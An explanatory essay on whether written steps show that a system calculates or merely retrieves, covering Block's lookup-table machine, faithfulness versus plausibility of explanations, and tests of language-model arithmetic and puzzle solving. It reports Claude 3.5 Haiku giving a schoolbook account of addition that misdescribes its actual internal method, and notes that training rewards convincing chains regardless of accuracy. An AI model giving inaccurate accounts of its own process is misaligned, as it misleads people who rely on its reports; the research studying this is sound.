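# Bare Answers, Worked Steps and Whether a System Reasons

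## Answers, steps and explanations

A schoolchild, a pocket calculator and a language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) can all answer that 36 plus 59 is 95, but nobody can tell from the answer alone how they got it. The child may have remembered the sum or worked it out. If the child also writes down some working, an onlooker will usually assume that the child got the answer that way. This is often right, but it is still an inference, because a system can show steps or show none, whether it retrieved the answer or calculated it.

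Philosophers of mind, psychologists who study arithmetic and researchers on language models have each worked on part of this problem. It has become pressing because many language models now output long sequences of steps before an answer, and people take those steps as evidence that the models reason.

### Five ways to arrive at 95

A lookup table pairs each possible question with a ready answer. A table for sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 needs only 10,000 entries. A device with this table answers 36 + 59 by finding that entry and printing 95, which is a *stored answer*. The device does no adding when it gets the question, though whoever filled in the table presumably did some beforehand.

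The entries could just as well be longer. Suppose the one for 36 + 59 reads "6 and 9 make 15, write 5, carry 1; 3 and 5 and 1 make 9; so 95". The device now prints a full piece of working, yet it carries no 1 and adds nothing. This is *stored working*, and it is as much a retrieval as the lone number was. (The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds entire conversations this way.)

A pocket calculator works out a sum in its circuits but displays only the result, such as 95. This result is a bare answer, meaning one given with no account of how it was produced. The addition behind it is an *unshown calculation*, and on the display its result looks exactly like a stored answer.

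Most people adding with pencil and paper produce *written steps on which the answer depends*. They add the ones, write a small 1 above the tens column, and read that 1 when they add the tens. Changing the 1 to a 2 before they read it would make their answer 105 instead of 95.

*After-the-fact steps* present a route to the answer that the person did not take. For example, a woman adds 36 and 59 by noticing that 59 is one short of 60, adding 36 and 60, and taking away 1 to get 95. When someone wants to see her working, she writes out column addition because that is how people usually show it. Those steps would still be after-the-fact if she wrote the columns first and the 95 underneath. If a man carries the 1 in his head and describes this a minute later, his steps are not after-the-fact, because he is accurately reporting a calculation he did but had not shown.

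Stored working, the pencil user's steps and the woman's after-the-fact columns can be identical, so a reader who has only the text cannot tell which is which. A calculated answer can also contain retrieved pieces. The person with the pencil most likely remembers that 6 and 9 make 15 and doesn't count it out, so it makes sense to ask separately how the person got the 95 and how they got the 15.

### Justifying, teaching, reporting

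"Explain your answer" is an ambiguous request. It can mean "justify your answer", which requires steps that prove 36 + 59 = 95. For example, 36 is 3 tens and 6 ones, and 59 is 5 tens and 9 ones. Together they make 8 tens and 15 ones. Ten of those ones make another ten, so the total is 9 tens and 5 ones. Column addition with a carry is shorthand for this argument.

The request can also be for a method that the listener could use on the next sum. Column addition both provides a method and shows that the answer is right, but an explanation can easily do one without the other. For example, subtracting 59 from 95 to get 36 proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't teach anyone how to find 95.

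The request may instead be for a report of the process, which would state the operations the system carried out on this occasion. A report is a claim about an event, so it can be false even if every line of arithmetic in it is true. The column argument is valid whether the 95 came from a table, from 36 + 60 − 1 or from a lucky guess, so it may not describe the process at all. A report can also be accurate without justifying the answer, as when a pupil forgets the carry, gets 85 and tells the teacher exactly what he did.

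Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, made this distinction for neural networks, the programs behind language models, whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers. She defined faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making process. She warned readers not to confuse it with correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a sound argument for the answer and does not depend on the model. Other uses of explanations, listed by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, include blame, persuasion and examination, in which the listener checks that the explainer has understood. A teacher who tells a class to show its work mostly wants to check the students' understanding.

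An experiment with this sum shows how far a justification can differ from a report. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for 36 + 59 in one word. It output 95. When they asked how it had got that, it output the schoolbook account, with 6 + 9 = 15, a carried 1 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. They traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had instead worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. The schoolbook account is a good justification of the answer but a wrong report of how the model reached it, so it belongs with the after-the-fact steps.

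### Faithful and plausible

Researchers call written steps *faithful* if they correctly represent the process that produced the answer, and *plausible* if they convince a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and complained that other researchers often blurred it. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. An accurate description of the two parallel routes would be faithful, though many readers would find it odd.

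Their example of the harm is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They also argued that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters who don't know how the model works can only judge how convincing an explanation sounds, and raters who did know would not need the explanation.

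An explanation can be useful without accurately describing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights parts of its input as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights always misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

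There are reasons to expect a gap between the two properties in language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, pointed out that developers train these models to generate plausible text, not to describe their own internal processes accurately. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar point about Haiku. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and separately learned how to add, so its explanations may not match its method.

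Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any account short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought a strictly faithful one would probably never be found. They wanted researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues use the word more narrowly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, applying it only to steps that are sound as well as accurate about the process. On that definition, the pupil who truthfully describes forgetting to carry has not given a faithful account, which seems awkward. It is clearer to treat soundness as part of justification and use "faithful" only for accuracy about the process.

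Some recent papers still blur the line between steps and explanations. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use written steps from language models and estimated that 244 treat the steps as a way to see how the model works. The count was 16 out of 42 papers in medicine and 17 out of 27 in autonomous systems such as self-driving cars. Those subsets are small, but in both fields a wrong belief about why a system produced its output could hurt someone.

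### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits and other characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, in which attention layers move information from one token position to another and the layers between them process the information at each position. The numbers the network computes along the way are called its activations. The program uses the last layer's output to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A language model produces all its output this way, one token at a time.

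A language model develops any method of adding during training, which adjusts the numbers in the network over huge amounts of text to improve its predictions of the next token. Nobody writes an addition routine for it. In the blog post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic describes billions of computations for every word and concedes that it does not understand how models do most of the things they do. The maker of a pocket calculator can look up how it adds, but finding out how a language model adds requires experiments.

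The stack has a fixed number of layers. If the model answers "36 + 59" with 95 straight away, any adding has to happen in the activations, within that fixed depth. If it first outputs "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", those tokens become part of the input, and later passes through the layers can use the written 1 much as a person uses a pencilled one. But the original question is still in the input too, so a later pass may get the answer directly from "36 + 59" and leave the written 1 unused, and the transcript would look the same.

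### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers had been training models to write out solutions to word problems since at least 2017. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that language models do badly at long calculations partly because they have to finish the whole calculation in one pass through a network of fixed depth. They let the model write intermediate results first, in a space they called a scratchpad. Their training text for 29 + 57 shows that 9 and 7 give 6 with a carry of 1, that 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8 with no carry, and that the answer is 86. They trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on these longer sums, while among models with one, larger models did better.

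Nye and colleagues remarked in a footnote that a transformer may be big enough to effectively memorise the correct solutions for all inputs up to a certain size. For two-digit sums, this is hard to rule out from the answers alone, which is one reason a correct answer of 95 is weak evidence of calculation.

Early in 2022 another Google team got models to write out steps without further training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before the question, eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In their illustration, the example is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and the question is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. When Roger's example contains only its answer, 11, the model answers 27. When the example also includes the steps, that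 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model outputs 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" calls the steps a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*, partly because solutions and explanations typically come after the answer. The order affected results on school-level word problems. When the steps came after the answer, the models did about as well as they did with no steps.

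Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that had ended in a correct answer, all from LaMDA, one of Google's models, and found 48 of them logically and mathematically correct. This checked whether the steps justified the answer, but reading the chains could not show whether they accurately described what the network did. The team granted that the steps resemble the way a person thinks a problem through, but added that this "does not answer whether the neural network is actually 'reasoning'", and left the question open.

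Some authors still distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the scratchpad as a workspace where a model stores results for reuse, and the chain of thought as a sequence in which values appear without being stored in this way. The difference seems to be one of format, since in both cases the tokens stay in the input and later passes can use them. "Chain of thought" now commonly means any steps a language model generates before its final answer.

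A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to generate a long chain of thought before answering, without needing worked examples in the prompt. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024, according to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final result and assign the reward automatically. This reward favours chains that end in correct answers, whether or not they describe what happened in the model's activations. Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to produce faithful chains.

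The public mostly cannot read these chains. OpenAI has kept the raw text of its reasoning models' chains private since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. In 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The company then released a rewritten summary of the chain, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Such a summary may misdescribe the chain, and the chain may misdescribe the computation, so anyone who asks whether the shown steps are faithful has to say whether they mean the summary or the chain.

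## Storing answers versus computing them

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that a system's behaviour settles whether it is intelligent. On that view, it would not matter whether the system retrieved its answers or worked them out. Block's argument used an imaginary machine that retrieves everything it outputs.

### The string-searching machine

Block started from the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool. His example was ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that Block put at about 200 lines. It did little more than respond to key words such as "father", yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room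 so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removed the judge and considered a stronger definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else.

Block then described a machine that meets this definition. English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long strings of sentences is finite. In some of these strings, the second speaker always replies sensibly. A very large, well-funded team could in principle list all of those and record them on tape, perhaps by deciding each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the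 interrogator then types C, the machine picks a string at random from those that begin with A, B and C, and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a thesis he called psychologism. The thesis rules out at least one way of producing sensible replies, but it doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. Block was happy to count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours.

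Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had the basic idea 25 years before Block. In *Automata Studies* (1956) they pointed out that a machine could in principle store a response to every possible input, including everything said so far, and merely look up each reply in a "dictionary". They thought such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition without doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking. Philosophers still usually credit Block, and many now call the machine Blockhead.

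### Objections and replies

One objection is that Block gave the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what a system does. He answered with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until it comes out that he has been passing each grandmaster's moves to the other. People who then stop calling Jones brilliant haven't changed what they mean by the word. Block added that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy, because its information processing is so elementary. He admitted that he could not say what richer kind of processing is needed for intelligence.

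The machine is also impossibly big. Block took from the psychologist George Miller an estimate of 10^30 (a 1 followed by 30 zeros) grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation might take 100 of these sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such an account. He also suggested ways to shrink the machine, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, but conceded that these only delay the point at which it becomes too big.

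His main reply works against a definition of thinking, and Turing probably wasn't offering one. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, pointed out that Turing spoke of a criterion for thinking and elsewhere denied that he was trying to define it. The claim "whatever passes the test thinks" could be true in the actual world, where nobody can store or search such a table, and false in some imaginary world where somebody can. That seems right. A long, good conversation can still be strong evidence of thought, though partly because no table of that size exists.

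Another objection is that the programmers have to know the test's time limit in advance. Block pointed out that people have limits too, and that few could pass a Turing test lasting ninety years. A critic can reply that people stop because of boredom, full memories or death, and that without these obstacles their grasp of language would let them go on indefinitely, whereas the machine would run out of stored strings. Block accepted this difference. But to state it, the critic has to separate a person's language mechanisms from memory and motivation, and so has to talk about what goes on inside the person.

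Daniel Dennett raised a more technical version of the objection. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, had written that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work, say by ten. Dennett therefore favoured a definition of intelligence that requires sensible replies produced without such an explosion. Block replied that this definition, too, puts a condition on internal processing and so concedes his thesis. He also found the condition ambiguous. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some variant of his machine might qualify, and if it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not. He then imagined a computer that simulates every particle in a person's body and so types whatever that person would type. It solves the same equations over and over, without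 an explosion, and Block thought it arguably unintelligent too. This example is much weaker than the string-searcher because the simulator does an immense amount of calculation, and Block conceded that his case about the simulator was incomplete.

Hanoch Ben-Yami agreed that the machine lacks intelligence but drew the opposite lesson. In *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005), he argued that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he wrote that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside". Block's set-up makes every reply during the hour sensible, so anyone who accepts Ben-Yami's argument has to find the fault outside those replies. One candidate is what happens after the hour, when the strings run out, which an observer could see without opening the machine.

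### How big a table of sums would be

A lookup table for an arithmetic operation on two numbers needs an entry for each pair, and numbers of up to n digits form 10^(2n) pairs. For three-digit numbers, that is a million entries, which would fit on a phone. For 20-digit numbers, it is 10^40, and a computer that filled in a billion entries a second would need about 3 × 10^23 years to finish.

Column addition needs 100 single-digit facts, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, a rule for carrying, and one step per column. Going from three-digit to 20-digit numbers adds 17 steps but no new facts.

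The table would still be quick to use. Block described a version of his machine that stores conversations as a branching tree, and a table of sums could have the same form. The device would follow one branch for each digit it reads and reach the sum of two 20-digit numbers after 40 moves. But the size of the table and the work of filling it grow exponentially with the number of digits.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) used arithmetic to argue that a rulebook for conversation cannot be a table. There is no largest number, so a finite rulebook that can answer every question about sums must contain a method for computing them. This argument doesn't apply to Block's machine, because nobody can type an arbitrarily long number in an hour. For conversations of limited length, Choi argued instead from the size of the table. Even for conversations of only 100 words, drawn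 from a vocabulary of 10,000, a table would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

### Entries that hold the working

The working for 36 + 59 takes about 60 characters and the bare answer takes two, so a table of worked answers is roughly 30 times as big as a table of bare ones. This factor stays about the same for longer numbers, because the working and the answer both grow column by column. Allowing one more digit in each number increases the table's size more, making it 100 times as big. Anyone who can store all the bare answers could therefore store the working too, if the numbers were one digit shorter.

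Follow-up questions don't help either, because the programmers of Block's machine foresaw them. If the interrogator asks how it got 95, it prints a sensible explanation. If the interrogator asks what it would have carried had the second number been 53, it correctly prints that there would have been nothing to carry.

Block notes that when the machine produces a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun for that very conversation, and a colleague may credit that programmer with the cleverness. In the same way, someone on the team carried the 1 when making the entry for 36 + 59. The working may accurately record what that person did, but it is false as a report of what the device did when it received the question.

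Displayed steps therefore cannot rule out storage on their own, but the range of questions that a system gets right can. If a device of ordinary size correctly adds any two 20-digit numbers that an examiner picks, it isn't reading the sums from a table (the next section covers tests of this kind). The argument also holds if the device prints only the sums. Written steps add almost nothing to it, because a store big enough for the answers would need to be only modestly larger to hold the steps too.

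Written steps are decent evidence that a pupil calculated an answer, because the answers at the back of a textbook usually come without working, and a pupil who copies them has no steps to show. Steps are weaker evidence that a language model calculated, because its training text contains a great many worked solutions.

### Where lookup turns into calculation

Storing and computing answers overlap, because people doing column addition look up digit facts such as 6 + 9 = 15. Butterworth and colleagues describe a model that Widaman and others proposed in 1989, in which people search a mental table for single-digit sums. For 5 + 3, the search covers an area of 5 by 3 cells. Widaman's group proposed this because the product of the two numbers best predicted how long people took to check a sum. Someone with enough storage could also use a table instead of computation for any task that has a finite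 number of questions.

There are also methods in between. A person who knew every sum of two-digit numbers by heart could add 20-digit numbers two columns at a time, with half as many steps. Larger blocks need more memory and fewer steps:

| Digits per block | Stored sums | Steps to add two 20-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 4 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 2 |
| 20 | 10^40 | 1 |

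The top row is the school method, the bottom row is the full lookup table, and every row gives the same answers. The bottom row differs from the others in more than degree, because it has only one block. There is no carry to pass along, so no part of the answer depends on an intermediate result.

The same thing happens if one starts with the table and compresses it. The online post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes a hypothetical test of a black box on 100 inputs, each a billion bits long. A table that simply listed the inputs and outputs would take at least 200 billion bits. The author then asks how far one could compress it and still call it a lookup table.

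A tree that stores the answers to addition problems can be compressed into column addition. Suppose the tree takes in the digits in pairs, starting with the ones, and prints one digit of the sum at each level. The first pair leads to one of 100 branches, but what lies further down each branch depends only on whether the pair adds up to ten or more. The 55 branches for pairs that add up to less than ten are therefore copies of one another, as are the other 45, and merging the copies leaves two branches, "carry" and "no carry". After the same merging at every level, the levels are all alike, so they can share one set of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with and without a carry coming in.

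Block claimed that his tree-shaped machine was no more intelligent than the one that searches a list, and he was surely right, because the tree merges only conversations that begin the same way. Merging branches that continue the same way has a different effect. The compressed adder treats 6 + 9 and 8 + 7 alike when it moves to the next column, because both carry a 1. No single merger turns lookup into calculation, but hardly anyone would call the finished adder a table of sums. Some of the richness that Block could not define may come from this second kind of merging.

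Choi tried to measure the difference between storing answers and computing them. He divides the base-2 logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of the system's description in bits. Outputs are independent if none can be predicted from the others. The examples here follow Choi in counting one output for each pair of numbers.

A table of one-digit sums has 100 entries of 5 bits each, and the base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, so the table scores 6.6/500, or 0.013. A table of two-digit sums has 10,000 entries of 8 bits each and scores only 0.00017. Column addition needs the 500-bit table and perhaps 100 bits of rules, however long the numbers are, so it scores 0.022 for two-digit numbers and 0.22 for 20-digit numbers. Choi calls the first pattern memorising and the second knowing, and maintains that they differ in kind because one score falls towards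 zero as the problems grow while the other rises without bound.

Choi's line does not quite separate storing from computing. An adding circuit made of logic gates needs more gates for every extra digit, so its score stays roughly level, and Choi says that such a circuit computes but does not know. A pocket calculator of this kind would therefore fall on the storing side of the line, although it retrieves no sums. The measure also has to count the bits a device actually stores. A few lines of code can generate the entire table of sums, so if "description" meant the shortest possible description, the table would score nearly as well as the method. Every real device also has a limit to the numbers it can handle. The score grows without bound only for a method supplied with endless paper, and Choi deliberately leaves the paper out of the description.

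Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed for a problem grow with its size, supports a more modest answer. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) observed that the gaps in this field are often so vast that one has to consider them qualitative as well as quantitative. His examples include the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it. The gap between storing sums and computing them is of this kind, because a table of sums grows exponentially with the number of digits, while the number of steps in column addition grows in proportion to it.

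But growth rates describe what happens as problems get larger, and Aaronson granted that they can mislead at practical sizes. An algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is exponential, yet in practice it would be much faster than one that takes n^10000. For two-digit numbers, the table has 10,000 entries, which is easy to store. The two methods differ in kind when the numbers can be any length, but that doesn't show how a particular system got 95.

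In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) proposed treating "it is just a Blockhead" as the null hypothesis about a language model, the default explanation that evidence has to overturn. They had some reason to take it seriously, because models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text, and neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of randomly labelled examples, where there is no rule to learn. They nevertheless concluded that language models do more than memorise, because models can also blend patterns from their training text into new outputs.

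Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asked whether models run entirely on memorisation and "stochastic table look-up" (lookup with an element of chance) or also use representations, which are internal states that stand in for some feature and guide what the system does. He argued that representations are partly responsible for what models do. For example, the carry in column addition represents the fact that the last column came to ten or more, and the next digit of the answer depends on it.

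Table size limits how much arithmetic the Blockhead hypothesis can explain. Millière and Buckner give Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 as having 340 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). A table for eight-digit sums would have 10^16 entries, nearly 30,000 for every parameter, so the model cannot have stored all those sums separately. It does have enough room to store two-digit sums like 36 + 59.

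## Telling recall from calculation by changing the problem

A language model may have stored the answer to 36 + 59, so an examiner who wants to know whether it can add should ask for a different sum, such as 4,718 + 2,596. Neither a stored 95 nor stored working that ends in 95 would help with that sum, but column addition still works and gives 7,314.

A right answer to a problem that the system cannot have stored shows that the system did more than look it up. A wrong answer shows less, because a pupil who wrongly answers 7,214 may still have added column by column and forgotten a carry. Even a long run of right answers is direct evidence only of what the system can do. It is indirect evidence of how the system got a particular answer, such as 95, because the system may store common sums and calculate rare ones.

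The system may also have found a shortcut. If a multiple-choice question offers 7,314 and three numbers that end in other digits, adding the last digits, 8 and 6, is enough to pick it. Quanta Magazine reported that Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on a set of analogy-like visual puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

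The simplest change keeps the wording of a question and replaces the numbers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic* with questions from GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths questions. They turned 100 of them into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They kept the new numbers in much the same range as the old ones so the arithmetic would not get harder.

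The 25 models' scores varied more than they should have from one set of 100 questions to another. Gemma2-9B, for example, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set than on its worst. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and 21 of the models scored higher on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions were in the training text. But GPT-4o and Llama3-8b did almost as well on the new versions, and a model that had only stored the original answers would have got nearly all of the new ones wrong.

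Changing the numbers in a problem can reveal that a model is recalling a stored answer, but not that it is recalling a stored method. A model may have learned that questions of a certain type call for a multiplication and then a subtraction, and apply those steps to whatever numbers it finds. It would then calculate the new answer without working out which steps the problem needs.

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem makes it easier to spot when a system is following a stored plan. Suppose Ann has 36 marbles, 5 of them slightly chipped, and Ben gives her 59 more. A system that tries to use every number in the question might subtract the 5 and answer 90 instead of 95. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause of this kind, accuracy fell by up to 65%, and showing the models several worked examples of the same question did not fix this. They concluded that the models were imitating solution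 steps from their training text and were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

The result is good evidence that the models misinterpreted the questions, but it does little to show that they had stored the answers. The stored answer to the marble question would be 95, and a system has to calculate to get 90. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine in 2026 all accepted that such failures may not carry over to the newest models.

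### Altered rules

An examiner can also keep the digits and change the rules. In base twelve, where the left-hand digit counts dozens, 36 + 59 is 93. Six and nine make fifteen, which is one dozen and three, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. A system that retrieves the familiar answer will give 95. A correct answer is strong evidence of calculation because the stored answer is wrong.

Failure on a changed problem is harder to interpret. Most people would be slow and unreliable in base twelve, but that wouldn't show that they had memorised all their ordinary sums. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewrote GSM8K questions with bigger numbers, with decimals or in base two. The accuracy of OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 26%. Some of that drop must come from the arithmetic, which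 is longer and more awkward in all three versions.

Their test with book titles avoids most of this. When it answered directly, the model was right 88% of the time when asked to capitalise a title in the usual way, but only 48% of the time when asked to capitalise the first letter of the last word. The second task seems easier, if anything, so the model had probably been retrieving well-known titles with their capitals already in place. When it wrote out steps, it was right only 27% of the time on the usual task and 53% on the unusual one, so retrieval seems to have been the better method for familiar titles.

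### Longer problems and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

Lengthening a problem is the most direct way to test whether a system is looking up answers in a memorized table, because the table soon becomes too big to store. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple applied this test to reasoning models. They chose four puzzles that they could make as long as they liked and wrote simulators that checked every move.

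The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The method is the same for any number of disks. The player moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and getting pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

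The team tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds fell to almost zero accuracy on large ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models started writing shorter chains of reasoning, although they were well below their length limit.

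One comparison suggested that familiarity with a puzzle mattered more than the length of its solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues thought that larger River Crossing puzzles were probably rare on the web. They granted that nobody can say which puzzle is easier for a model without knowing the model's training text.

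Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. They later dropped those cases and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs.

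Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space or stopped to keep their output short. One model stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen accepted that most models had failed before nine disks. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40 of 255, far short of any limit.

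A third possibility is that small errors accumulate, though this doesn't fully explain the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens in a row right with probability p^T, which is only 37% for p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000. But a model that got 999 of every 1,000 moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, yet with eight its chains contained hardly any correct solutions.

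Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials, and he took this to show that their reasoning was intact. This is weak evidence, because a model could have recalled the program. Shojaee and colleagues noted that standard versions are probably in the training data. Adding disks makes a list of moves harder to recall, but the program is the same for 15 disks as for three.

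Shojaee and colleagues had also tried putting the solution method into the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on the less familiar checkers puzzle. The two results are consistent, since a model may be able to write out a method, or have one in front of it, and still be unable to carry it out for long, much as a pupil can recite the rule for carrying and then get 85 for 36 + 59. The way to test whether either can carry out a method is to ask them to use it on a new case.

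By 2026, the models in this dispute were out of date. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong and came from a quirk in how companies had trained the older models, one that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5" do not share. He presented this as a claim to check, saying it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, agreed that newer models get further, but thought that most of the time they are probably drawing on more examples without having learned the algorithm.

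Both could be right about some tasks, and we can't decide between them from a higher limit alone. It would help to know how accuracy falls as problems get longer. The decline should be gradual if the system follows a procedure with occasional slips, but abrupt if it relies on examples and the problems become longer than those examples.

### Models with known training text

Most of these tests depend on guesses about what a model has already seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training their own models only on short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write the intermediate string as a step.

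On combinations they had practised, the models got the whole chain right every time. The team then trained models on three of the four possible pairings and tested them on the fourth, which was to move the first letter to the end twice. The models got the whole chain right only 0.01% of the time, though they had practised that move as both a first and a second step. Their written steps were correct, but their final answers were almost always wrong. When the team trained models on the two operations in one order and tested them in the other, every answer was right but every set of steps was wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so models that wrote the practised steps still ended with the correct string.

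Zhao and colleagues also report a score of zero when the test included an operation missing from the training text. That means little, because neither a model nor a person could work out what an operation's name stands for without having seen the operation. The results for length are more informative. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four.

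They offer a theorem in support:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on any one problem, n is the number of training examples, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 if both come from the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. The error can never exceed B, so the theorem gives no useful bound once Δ reaches one half. Δ is 1 between four-letter and five-letter strings, so any result from a perfect score to total failure is consistent with the theorem. A child who practises on two-digit sums and then adds five-digit numbers correctly is consistent with it too, so the case against the models rests on the experiments.

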